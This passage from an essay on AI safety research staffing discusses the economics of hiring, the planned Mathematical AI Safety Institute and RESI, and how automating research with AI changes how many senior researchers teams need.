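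Whether to expand an existing line of research or start a new one depends on how quickly extra people become less useful. Suppose the value of a line rises with the square root of the number of people working on it. Adding 10 people to a line that already has 100 increases its value by about 0.5. Putting them on an equally promising new line would create a value of 3.2, more than six times as much. But most new ideas fail. If the new line has less than a 15 per cent chance of being as promising as the existing one, the 10 people should join the existing line.

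This is a good reason for a funder to be sceptical when a group asks for thirty more people to do what it already does, but a weaker reason to prefer small organisations, since a large one can also start new lines of research. Resolution says its list of research areas isn't fixed and will depend on the directors it attracts. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a separate new non-profit whose founders come from cryptography and other fields. They want to turn vague ideas about safety into precise definitions, much as cryptographers did for secrecy, and then design systems that provably meet them. It isn't obvious that their work would go better inside Resolution, although the two groups will probably want some of the same people.

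### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

The Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) will be an early test of how quickly an organisation can grow by recruiting experienced people from another field. It aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 by that September. According to Jackson's *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, Tsimerman founded it with Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and they are also recruiting theorists from computer science and physics. Tsimerman had won the Fields Medal, one of the top prizes in mathematics, two months earlier.

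MAISI's planned numbers look more dramatic than they are when compared with the staff numbers of other safety organisations. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that the plan is to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members together in the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. Thirty visitors for half a year are equivalent to 15 full-time staff for a year. At $300,000 a year each, those 15 would cost $4.5 million, well within the first $10 million from Coefficient Giving. A hundred people for a full year would cost $30 million, so the second stage probably depends on new grants. Jackson reported in November that the institute was still looking for more funders.

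Tsimerman told Be Giant, in *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, that MAISI would first have its mathematicians learn existing theories. The institute will run seminars and working groups like a university department, but will skip formal peer review when it would slow publication. He said its team would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem of safe superintelligence before MAISI opened.

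Such an institute may find plenty of recruits. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes senior academics who fear that AI is making their life's work pointless and ask what they should do instead. Many have run research groups for decades, so they have the supervisory experience that safety organisations lack. But they are beginners in AI safety. A professor who can spot a promising theorem may not know which theorems would make an AI system safer, and somebody at MAISI will have to teach her.

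The number of mathematicians at MAISI in September 2027 will show only that it can recruit. Better evidence would be how many of the first visitors continue after their semester, how many start to supervise younger researchers, and whether people elsewhere use their results. If many do well, the shortage of senior researchers will seem partly due to not searching outside the usual circles, and funders will have less reason to make groups wait. If most return to their old subjects, the shortage is probably real, and $10 million will have been a fairly low price for learning that.

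### When AI does some of the research

Although Resolution plans to hire, its founders expect most of their impact to come from automated research if that succeeds. They point out that AI systems that write and run code have improved rapidly since late 2025, so they can now carry out experiments. They also cite AI's disproof in 2026 of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Tsimerman, who had tried to solve the problem, called the result really impressive.

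The conjecture was a clearly stated problem with a checkable answer. Alignment researchers also have to decide which theorems are worth proving and which definitions capture what they care about, and Resolution's founders think current AI is much worse at this than the best humans. They plan to check automated work with both proofs and experiments, and to have models from one developer check the work of models from another. They aren't confident that this will work in time, because mistakes of judgement are hard to catch. Resolution is still a very large bet that at least part of AI safety research can be automated. Astral Codex Ten took the opposite view of similar work, calling AI safety research "un-automatable" when it recommended MAISI to mathematicians worried about their jobs.

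Automation makes a team's output depend less on its size, but how much less depends on the work that people still do. Suppose a researcher spends 60 per cent of her time writing code and running experiments, and 40 per cent choosing questions and checking results. If AI makes the first part ten times faster and leaves the second unchanged, a project takes 46 per cent as long as before, so twelve people can do the work of 26. If she also has to spend 50 per cent more time choosing and checking, because the AI makes subtle mistakes, twelve people can do the work of 18. Both figures are below the forty people our group wanted to employ.

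So far automation seems to be increasing the demand for senior people. In the MATS interviews, employers said experienced engineers got much more out of AI tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, whereas juniors often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. If they are right, the backlog of rejected juniors could grow even as organisations complain more about not finding staff.

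Headcount will therefore become a poorer measure of a research organisation's capacity. A better measure would combine the number of people who can direct and check research with the amount of computing each of them has. If a funder won't pay for new posts at a strong team of twelve, but lets the team buy as much research done by AI as it can supervise, much less might now be lost than in 2023. Policy groups will probably benefit less from AI, because their staff have to build relationships with officials and with people who disagree with them. The employers MATS interviewed expected this work to become more important as AI took over technical tasks.
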